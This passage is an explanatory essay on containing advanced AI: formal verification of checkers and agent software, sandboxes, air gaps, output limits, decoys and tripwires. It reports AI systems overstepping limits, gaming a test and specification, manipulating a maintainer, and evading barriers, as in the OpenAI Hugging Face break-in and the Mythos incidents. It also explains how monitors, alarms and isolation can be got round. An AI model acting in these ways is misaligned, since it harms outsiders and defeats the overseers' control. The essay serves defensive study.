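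Lean, the proof system mathematicians use most, is built around a small checker of this kind, called the kernel. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code, made with the company's AI model Claude. Written versions ran to over 250,000 pages. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a journalist's prediction that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

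A proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false because it also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since Lean would reject any proof of the statement. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be worse, because Lean would accept a proof of it and readers would believe something nobody had proved.

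Short statements in familiar terms are therefore much safer. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. By contrast, a recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

Checkers also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a flaw. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the flaw, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have the same flaw. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that one bogus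 proof could exploit both the kernel's flaw and an unrelated one in nanoda. A second checker protects well against honest mistakes, but a capable adversary can look for a flaw in each.

The Lean developer Joachim Breitner responded by writing a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. Reviewers can study that one proof before they receive any hostile proof. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding checker bugs in 2026, but that he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit one in Lean unless someone asked it to.

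Even opening a hostile proof is risky, because a Lean project can run arbitrary commands on the computer that builds it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For the most dangerous cases, which include "unaligned AI", it recommends building the project in an isolated environment, exporting only the proof, and checking it elsewhere with several checkers. People should also check which axioms a proof uses. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits (2026) showed a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's usual marks of approval. Listing the axioms immediately exposed the trick, which used a flaw outside Lean's kernel.

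### A proof that covers every action an agent could take

An AI agent is a model together with ordinary software that carries out its requests, such as opening a file or calling a tool. Nobody can currently prove much about how a large model will behave, but the surrounding software is a conventional program. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) therefore prove properties of the software and assume nothing about the model's goals or abilities. At each step, the model may return any action the software's interface can express, and the proof must hold for all of them, so it also applies to a superintelligence.

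The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step, where s is the software's state beforehand, a is the AI's action, e is the effect on the outside world and s′ is the state afterwards. The theorem has two premises:

1. In a simple model of the software, every step obeys the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
2. The detailed description of the software matches the simple model. They start in matching states. Whenever the software takes a step, the model can take one with the same action, a matching effect and a matching final state. If the model's step obeys its policy, the software's step does too.

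These premises imply that Π(s, a, e, s′) holds at every step the software takes, for every possible AI. If the simple model is given the same actions as any run of the software, the two stay in step by the second premise. Each of the model's steps is safe by the first premise, so the software's steps are also safe by the last part of the second premise.

Suppose an agent may write files only in the folder /work. It can send "write this text to this location" or "stop". In the simple model, the software writes the file if the location is inside /work and otherwise does nothing. Proving the first premise then means checking three cases, which are a location inside /work, a location outside it, and "stop". None of them leads to a file being written outside /work. The proof holds no matter how capable the agent is or how many requests it sends.

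Trying to prove the second premise exposes errors in the real code. Suppose the code checks only that the location begins with "/work". An agent could then ask to write to "/work/../keys/master". The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the file would end up in /keys. The simple model never writes there, so no matching step exists. The proof would fail, and the programmer would find the mistake before running the agent.

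But this works only if the proof describes an effect by the file's actual location. If it uses the path as written in the request, "/work/../keys/master" counts as inside /work, and the proof succeeds even though the folder isn't secure.

### What was proved about PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that code meets stated conditions. Their interface has four types of action, and they proved that an agent using it can read files only under a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny verified each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, then translated the verified code into Python. When the team tested the Python code with both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

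These results are narrower than the folder example because they restrict reading but not writing. They also restrict which tools the agent calls, but not what those tools do once called. If the approved list includes a tool that runs any command, the agent can do whatever that tool can. The published condition for reading requires the recorded path to "start with" the folder's name. Whether this excludes paths containing ".." depends on how the rest of the code handles paths.

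AI models wrote the specifications and proofs. Dafny checks the proofs, so the risk lies in the specifications. In one experiment, an agent was supposed to read only approved documents. The AI model writing the specification could see the agent's code, and found that the standard template had a list for tool calls but none for documents. It left the tool-call list empty, which made the rule that every tool call on the list must be approved trivially true. The specification passed all three of the team's quality tests and the final proof, although it placed no restriction on the documents. When the team hid the code, the model used the list to record documents instead, so the rule was no longer trivially true.

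### Effects that bypass the verified software

The guarantee applies to a running agent only if every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. It fails if the agent can open a network connection directly or exploit a bug in Python, the operating system or the hardware. They mention Copy Fail, a flaw disclosed in April 2026 that let ordinary programs take control of Linux computers and had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, as a second layer of protection, although sandboxes also failed in 2026.

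Actions that the policy permits can also do harm. An agent confined to /work can still write a persuasive false report there, or a program with a hidden flaw that an employee later runs. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their method because it cannot evaluate what a message means. This may be the biggest gap against a superintelligence, since people will want to read what it writes.

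Moon and Varshney argue that what remains uncertain is whether the specification matches the running software, and that this doesn't become harder to establish as AI improves. That is right about whether a gap exists. But a more capable AI is more likely to find one:

chance of failure = chance that a usable gap exists × chance that the AI finds it

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a verified system has a usable gap. An AI that would find such a gap one time in ten has a 0.5% chance of getting through, and a superintelligence that would always find it has a 5% chance. If an ordinary system is certain to have a gap, the same two AIs would get through 10% and 100% of the time. The verified system becomes less reliable as the AI improves, but the risk can't exceed the chance that a gap exists, which defenders can lower by careful work beforehand. How low they can get it depends on how often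 verified systems have gaps in practice.

### The record of a verified kernel

The best long-term evidence comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs out of each other's memory, so running software like PocketFlow on a verified kernel could cover one of the levels that Moon and Varshney's proof leaves out. The developers proved that seL4's C code behaves exactly as specified. For some versions, they also proved that the compiled kernel behaves like the C code, and that one program can't change another's data or obtain its secrets without authorisation.

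According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a case of the verified code departing from its specification since the developers finished the proof in 2009. The code is about 10,000 lines long and has been in use for over a decade. The team has found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, and small defects in every kind of unverified code that the verified versions rely on. This comparison is fairer than one with ordinary software, because the same people wrote the verified and unverified code to similar standards. But the record is against human testers and attackers, and seL4 is unusually small and simple.

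seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong:

- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct.
- The hardware must work as described, and nobody may have tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or behave properly, since they could overwrite the kernel.
- The model of the hardware must include every channel through which secrets could leak.

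The developers say that the last assumption is false. Their proof of secrecy doesn't cover timing, so one program might signal to another by making it run slightly slower. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes continuing work on timing channels and on a version for several processor cores.

A published list of assumptions helps defenders more than it helps a superintelligence looking for places to attack, because defenders can remove devices, inspect a few thousand lines of code or extend the proof. The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed the compiler was correct, and the developers have since replaced that assumption with a proof for supported hardware.

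### The flaws AI found in ordinary software

In 2026 AI systems searched ordinary software for flaws more thoroughly than people ever had. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the year's count of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly update for July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes. Several large organisations, including Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration, had outages in November, which suggests that the hurried repairs were causing failures.

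Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to a Google report covered in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026). Most of these flaws had presumably survived earlier testing and use until better search methods exposed them, since software didn't become twice as bad in seven months. The Google researchers found that AI was changing both the pace of discovery and the kinds of flaws people find.

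This is fairly direct evidence about the second factor in the equation above, the chance that an attacker finds a gap. Any unverified layer that human experts have tested and approved may contain many flaws that a more capable AI could find. But the evidence doesn't show that disaster follows at once, because exploitation grew much more slowly than discovery. Attackers used 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025. This slower growth is less reassuring when the adversary is an AI trying to escape one particular computer, because a single flaw in the right place might be enough.

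Defenders can use the same AI systems to find flaws first, and every repair leaves fewer for an attacker. But they can't tell from a long list of repairs how many flaws remain, or whether a better searcher would find thousands more. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws in the code it covers, including those nobody has thought of.

### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Some researchers want to go further and prove that an AI's actions will not cause harm. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make this case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". They argue that even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible, and that people can use an AI to find proofs and then check them with simple software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets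 out a general scheme. The scheme needs a world model that predicts what an AI's actions will do, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the actions meet the specification, or at least proves an upper limit on the risk that they don't.

Results in mathematics support the verifier better than the other two parts, which have to describe the world correctly. No checker can confirm that they do. For example, the designers of a machine that makes DNA to order could prove that its software refuses every sequence on a list of known dangerous ones. To prove that the machine will never make anything harmful, they would need a precise and correct account of which sequences harm people, including sequences that nobody has ever made.

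Social harm is even harder to specify. *AI and World Models* (2026), which supports putting a provably safe guardrail around an AI, argues that the world model would have to cover people's social lives and their understanding of one another as well as physics. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because they seldom have a mathematical definition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports further research but concludes that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave.

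A more theoretical objection seems less serious. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed verifier can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. Developers who accept only certified actions would therefore lose some useful ones, but the result doesn't imply that a verifier would approve dangerous ones. The paper suggests that each action come with its own proof, which would be much easier to check.

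Errors in the world model would do more damage, because a capable AI might search for them, as the Go attackers searched for positions that KataGo misjudged. If these errors let through one harmful plan in 100,000, an AI that submits a million harmful plans would get about ten approved on average, even if the verifier works perfectly. Developers could limit the number of submissions, but an AI with its own copy of the world model could search for errors privately.

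*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, aims more modestly to prove security properties of AI systems and their supporting infrastructure. It ranks this goal ninth in importance and predicts that AI coding agents will make it practical on a larger scale. Formal proofs in mathematics certainly take less time to produce now. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI could also make verified software faster to produce, but people would still have to read the specifications and decide whether they rule out the right things.

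## Isolation and restricted permissions, and how they fared in 2026

Verified software can block an AI from opening a forbidden file, but the AI's makers can also leave the file off the computer. Containment means limiting a system's effects by controlling its surroundings rather than its goals, and much of it consists of leaving things out. An AI can't send data over a network connection it doesn't have, however intelligent it is.

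Let A be the set of actions open to an AI, and let V measure how well a plan serves its purposes. If its makers take some actions away and leave a smaller set A′, then

best V using only A′ ≤ best V using A

because every plan that uses only A′ was already available. As long as nothing else changes, losing an action can't improve the AI's best plan, and this is true at any capability gap. How much the AI loses depends on what remains. If there is another route to the same result, a superintelligence will probably find it and lose almost nothing. If its makers have closed the last route, intelligence won't reopen it. The difficulty is that they may not know everything that A contains. The radio signals in Danaher's summary of Bostrom are an action that most people would have left off the list.

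### Deciding what an AI needs

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave computer security its standard rule for restricting access, the principle of least privilege. Under this rule, every program and user gets only the access that the job requires. For example, a program that prints invoices is allowed to read the customer list but not change it, so an attacker who takes over the program still can't corrupt the list.

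In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, build a framework for AI around this principle. They concentrate on an AI's surroundings because researchers still know too little about which capabilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control. They want developers and policymakers to examine:

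- the deployment context, which is the AI's task and environment, including whether it is high-stakes (such as a power grid or AI research itself) and whether a failure could spread to other systems
- affordances, such as an internet connection, including whether the task needs each one and what actions it would make possible
- permissions, which are the uses of those affordances that people have authorised, and which should be the minimum for the task

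An AI that helps a company answer customers might need an email account, which is an affordance. The company could give it permission to write drafts but not to send them. Stix and colleagues add that a future AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more affordances and permissions.

Developers can decide whether an AI needs an affordance much more easily than they can list everything the affordance would make possible. According to the pointlessness argument, defenders can't foresee what a more capable agent would do. That is a good objection to relying on such a list, but withholding an affordance doesn't require foreseeing its uses. Developers who expect a large capability gap should therefore remove every affordance the task doesn't need and use permissions only to restrict the rest.

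Cyber security agencies from five countries now give similar advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Its recommendations include isolation, strict control of privileges and continuous monitoring, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

### Sandboxes, air gaps and one-way links

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that when a model uses a tool, for example to run code it has written, the testers carry out that action in an isolated sandbox. Sandboxes are inexpensive and easy to reset, but most are made of ordinary software, and a flaw in that software may let the model escape.

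A computer behind an air gap has no network connection, so an AI cannot use flaws in network software to get out. But people still carry data and devices across the gap. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges whose control systems were not connected to the internet. It probably got in on USB sticks.

Air-gapped computers can also leak. In *Fansmitter* (2016), Mordechai Guri and colleagues used the fan noise of a computer without speakers to send data to a phone in the same room, at up to 900 bits an hour. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take 17 minutes to send, but a one-terabyte file would take about a million years. An AI could therefore leak a password this way but not a copy of itself, unless it found a much faster channel.

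A one-way link, or data diode, carries data in only one direction. It can be an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. Because the detector can't emit light, no command can reverse the link. A link that runs only towards the AI lets its makers give it documents without letting anything out. One that runs only outwards lets the AI report results but not see how the outside world reacts. The AI then can't improve an attack by trial and error, the way the Go attackers did, unless people carry the reactions back in.

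### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky argued against isolation long before any AI could test it. In 2002 he offered a role-play to people who were sure they would never let a confined AI out. He played the AI, the other person played its guard, and they exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. The guard could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Yudkowsky could make any argument but couldn't offer real bribes. Both people who played that year let him out. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), he writes that he later played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two.

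Yudkowsky keeps the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the guards. Three successes in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even that range assumes the guards were a random sample, and they were volunteers. A guard who releases a pretend AI also loses some money at most. But the two refusals are hardly reassuring, because Yudkowsky is not a superintelligence. The games do show that some people who feel certain they would refuse are wrong.

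They also tested only one arrangement, in which a guard talks freely with the AI and can release it without anyone else's help. Dividing a key between several people makes persuasion harder, unless the same approach works on all of them. A guard with no means of releasing the AI can't be talked into doing it, but could still carry a message out.

### Is containment undecidable?

A more technical objection comes from *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), in which Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no program can decide in general whether an AI would harm people. They start from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly say, for every program T and input x, whether T will eventually stop when it runs on x. Now suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, a program that always says correctly whether another program would harm people. It could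 solve the halting problem as follows:

1. Take any program T and input x.
2. Write a new program P that runs T on x in a harmless simulation and, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. Ask the checker whether P would harm people.

P does harm only if T stops, so the checker's answer about P would also show whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every program T and input x, so a perfect harm checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to superintelligence by assuming it could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world.

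The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. The same steps show that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will delete a user's photos. People still run untrusted programs safely by using a computer that has no photos on it.

Turing's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong, but it allows one that sometimes returns "don't know". Such a checker approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe, and developers run only approved programs. This excludes some harmless programs, but it also excludes every harmful one as long as the checker's definition of harm is right.

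Developers also get to choose which program they build. Suppose a device runs an AI for one hour and reads the first character of its output. If the character is Y, the device turns on a green light, and otherwise it turns on a red one. Predicting which light will come on may be as hard as running the AI. But it is easy to see that the device will turn on one of the two lights and do nothing else, whatever AI is inside. The proofs about agent software in the previous section also covered every possible action instead of predicting the AI's choice. Whether the hardware allows any other effect and whether people might do something harmful when they see a green light are still serious questions, but computability theory doesn't make them unanswerable.

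### What stood between the models and the internet in 2026

In 2026 AI developers and testers disclosed several cases in which models reached real systems during tests of their hacking ability or got out of a sandbox. News coverage often treated these as one kind of event. But in some of them a model defeated a barrier, and in others there was no barrier to defeat:

| Case | What was meant to keep the model off the open internet | What happened |
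|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed in April | A secured sandbox | The model defeated it, on instructions |
| OpenAI's research models, May to July | A sandbox connected to one internal service | The models defeated it, without instructions |
| Four incidents with Anthropic's models | An isolated test environment | Someone had left the connection open by mistake |
| AISI's test in July | Nothing | The testers had allowed internet access |

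Testers told an early version of Mythos Preview to get around a sandbox's network restrictions and contact a researcher. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) records that the model did both, then posted details of the escape on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic said that the model didn't reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a model) or the company's internal systems. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, list the escape among the model's unauthorised actions without mentioning the instruction. Because testers had asked for the escape, it is evidence of the model's capability, and only the posting is evidence of what the model would do unasked.

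### How OpenAI's models got out

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to find the answers to a very hard test of hacking ability, which they were taking without the filters that OpenAI puts on released models. The models had no direct internet access. The one exception to their isolation was an internal service for installing software, and they found a previously unknown flaw in it.

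OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run first gained unintended access to the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed access of this kind in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security incident didn't learn what it meant. In early July, heavy activity by the agents crashed the service. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had found another way out through it, and on 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. The security alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, 54 days after the first access.

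Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

OpenAI had also meant to keep most of the agents isolated from one another, but the agents left messages on the shared service, so those on separate tasks could share findings and ask for help. The earlier calculation assumed independent attempts, so it understates the danger of repeated attempts by agents that can build on each other's partial successes.

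The test probably encouraged this behaviour. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. For these tests, OpenAI also hadn't switched on its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

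This is strong evidence against relying on an ordinary sandbox with a working connection. These models were not superintelligent, and they escaped again within days of a repair, much as new attackers kept beating each repaired version of KataGo. It is weaker evidence against isolation in general, because the models escaped through the one connection OpenAI had kept open for useful work. Mythos Preview seems to have already had some internet access too, since the AI Incident Database describes it as obtaining "broader" access. None of the cases in the table tested a full air gap.

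### Tests that had no barrier

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for models that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. According to the test instructions, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the connection open. The models got in with basic techniques, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

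Telling a model that it has no internet access does not prevent it from reaching the internet. In these tests it made things worse, because the models had reason to think they could not reach real systems and so could mistake them for part of the exercise.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but changed its mind after a longer investigation. Anthropic (2026) extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and describes a fourth incident, from January. It also concludes that the models tended to explain away good evidence that they were on the real internet. In one experiment, researchers replayed the most worrying run by the model Mythos 5, with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence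 was unambiguous.

Another model stopped its attack on its own once it realised the target was real. Anthropic first reported this as an encouraging sign. But when researchers replayed the run from various points, the model kept attacking in most of the replays, so the good outcome may have been luck.

AISI's testers had deliberately given their models internet access because human attackers have it too. They ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.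 AISI found no resulting harm and stresses that no model escaped from its sandbox or tried to.

The maintainer's refusal is a small piece of evidence about real persuasion, which the role-plays could only simulate. The report warns against taking much comfort from it, because the margin between success and failure was sometimes narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

In AISI's test, only Mythos 5's own judgement could have kept it from attacking outsiders. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that judgement in simulated copies of the incident. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected,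 which seems right. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) likewise warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

These incidents show how easily people can be wrong about whether a barrier exists. Anthropic mistakenly believed for months that its test environments were sealed. Someone can check this by trying to connect to the internet from inside, which takes no insight into superhuman strategies. Such checks are among the easiest preparations, and they are worth making whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

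### Models that insiders call hard to contain

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) is the most alarming account, but also the least specific. It is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said recent advances had made unreleased models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

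This many sources are hard to dismiss, and people inside the companies may know of failures that nobody has published. But the article gives no details of the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the models got past strong barriers, used openings left for useful work, or misbehaved where there were no barriers. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Developers can close an open connection in an afternoon, but a model that regularly crosses well-built barriers would be a reason not to run it.

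People outside AI companies can isolate the systems an AI might attack, even if they know nothing about how its makers confine it. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate has told critical infrastructure operators to be ready to isolate their systems for three months. The advice mainly concerns criminals and hostile states, but a power station that can run without the internet is harder for any remote attacker to reach.

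### Every useful output is also a channel

Developers could prevent nearly all of these incidents by isolating an AI completely and never looking at its output, but then the AI would be of no use to them. Even partial isolation slows research and testing. OpenAI's tighter controls slowed its research, and in August its largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold. AISI paused its riskiest tests after the July incident and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), could resume most of its work only around the start of October. In *Forget the sandbox*, Sabin (2026) writes that the security industry is looking for ways to control AI agents without making them less useful.

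Limiting an AI's output makes the trade-off measurable. If the AI's answer can be any one of N messages, the answer carries at most log₂ N bits of information, however intelligent the AI is. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Ten such answers allow about a thousand combinations, and thirty allow about a billion.

Suppose chemists have eight candidate drugs they have already judged safe enough to test, and they ask a confined superintelligence which to test first. The answer carries three bits. If the AI is trying to help, they start with the best of the eight, and if it is trying to do harm, they start with the worst, which they were willing to test anyway. The harm is limited in this way however much more capable the AI is than the chemists, but the benefit is limited too, because the AI can't tell them about a ninth drug. A page of free text could describe one, but it could also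 describe a poison that looks like a drug, and nobody can vet every possible page in advance.

The limit has to cover everything people can observe. If the AI can choose in which second of an hour its answer appears, the timing carries almost 12 more bits. The chemists can remove this channel by having the computer always display the answer at the end of the hour.

A cap on the amount of output also protects large secrets much better than small ones. If an AI's total output is limited to two gigabytes a day, it would need at least 500 days to smuggle out a one-terabyte copy of itself, which gives its makers a long time to notice. But the cap would not stop a false warning of 200 characters that frightens someone into letting the AI out.

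Proofs are easier to isolate than most AI output because a machine can check them. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come to about 680 megabytes if its 17 million lines averaged 40 characters, which leaves plenty of room for hidden messages. An isolated checker that reports only whether the proof is valid would reduce the output to a single bit. Mathematicians would then know that the hypothesis is true but not why, and many would want to read the proof.

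This temptation grows with capability, because the more an AI can do, the more its developers give up by confining it and the more a competitor gains by being less careful. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in high-stakes settings with broader affordances and permissions. Even a limit that would hold against a superintelligence won't help if developers have lifted it by the time they build one.

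## Tripwires: decoys, alarms and capability thresholds

When isolation fails, the people in charge need to find out quickly and do something about it. Bostrom's tripwires are meant for this. To work, a tripwire needs:

- a sensor that registers the event
- a condition, fixed beforehand, for when the event counts
- a response that starts without a debate
- someone who has to carry out the response and can't quietly waive it

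Suppose a company adds an unused administrator account to its network. The login record is the sensor, and the condition is any attempt to log in. The response automatically cuts the AI's network connection and freezes its computers. The security officer on duty must then keep them frozen until an investigation is over.

In May 2026, a team noticed that OpenAI's agents had unintended internet access, but OpenAI continued its tests. If a rule had required all tests to stop after any unexpected connection until a named person had explained it, the incident might have ended about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, without anyone needing to understand what the agents were planning.

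A tripwire's sensor shouldn't depend on the AI's honesty. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 13* suggests programming an AI to stop and wait for instructions once it is 99.95% sure that it has advanced its goal by at least 1%. People could then see where it was heading before it did much damage. This might work well with an AI that makes honest mistakes, but the sensor is the AI's own estimate, which a hostile AI could misreport.

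### Decoys

Bostrom proposed combining tripwires with "honey pots", which tempt a badly motivated AI into revealing itself. Companies already use similar traps, such as decoy credentials, against human intruders. These are passwords or keys that look valuable but that no legitimate task requires, so any use of them is suspicious.

Decoy keys are unusually strong against a superior intelligence. A real key is a random string of digits, so no amount of intelligence can tell it apart from a decoy generated in the same way from the digits alone. If a folder contains one real key and 19 decoys, an AI with no other information has a 5% chance of picking the real one first. The AI in the earlier example, which prefers to cooperate unless its chance of success is above 60%, would leave the folder alone.

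The weak point of decoy keys is that other information can reveal which key is real. Programs use the real key, staff mention it in emails, and its file changes whenever they replace it. A more capable AI would infer more from these traces, so defenders have to hide them or give every decoy an equally convincing history.

A decoy that the AI knows nothing about can catch it but can't deter it. Another participant in the same discussion mentions the doomsday machine in the film *Dr Strangelove*, which would destroy the world automatically after an attack. It deters nobody in the film because its owners haven't announced it yet. Developers can both catch and deter the AI by telling it that some keys are decoys but not which ones.

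Other behavioural tripwires don't need a decoy. If an agent's task involves three approved network addresses, a connection to any other address can set off an alarm. The defenders don't have to list the bad addresses or guess why the AI would try to reach them.

### False alarms when real attempts are rare

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a month, and in ten of them the agent is really trying to escape. A monitor flags 90% of the real attempts and only 1% of the harmless sessions, which sounds accurate. But by Bayes' rule,

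share of alarms that are real = (10 × 0.9) / (10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09%

The company gets about 10,000 alarms a month, and nine of them are real. If each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all is full-time work for about 16 people. If each alarm automatically shut the system down, the system would shut down about every four minutes, and somebody would soon disconnect the alarm.

The company could run a second check on every flagged session. If this check is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it removes most of the false alarms. Alternatively, the company could plant a decoy that only 30% of real attempts touch, but that a harmless session touches by accident only once in a million:

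| Alarm | Real attempts caught, out of 10 | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Monitor and second check | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Decoy | 3 | 1 | 75% |

The decoy misses most attempts, but ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of setting it off at least once. It is also the only one of these alarms that could reasonably trigger an automatic shutdown. The monitor is still useful for deciding which sessions people should read.

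As with the keyholders, it is doubtful that the attempts are independent. If the AI learns to recognise the decoy, it may avoid it in all ten. An AI could also set off alarms on purpose, through what look like innocent mistakes, until staff stopped taking the alarms seriously. One defence is to treat a sudden rise in false alarms as another reason to stop the AI.

### Capabilities that trigger a commitment

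Some tripwires measure what an AI can do, whether or not it has done anything wrong. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky explains if-then commitments, which he helped develop. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or further development if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, its developer would have to make sure that determined users reliably fail to get this help and that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights.

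People who disagree about when such a capability will arrive can still agree on this kind of commitment. Those who think the capability is imminent expect the commitment to bring safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looks for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon and do enormous damage without demanding safeguards. As a rough standard, he asks for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. He suggests six:

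- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state to develop far more damaging weapons of these kinds
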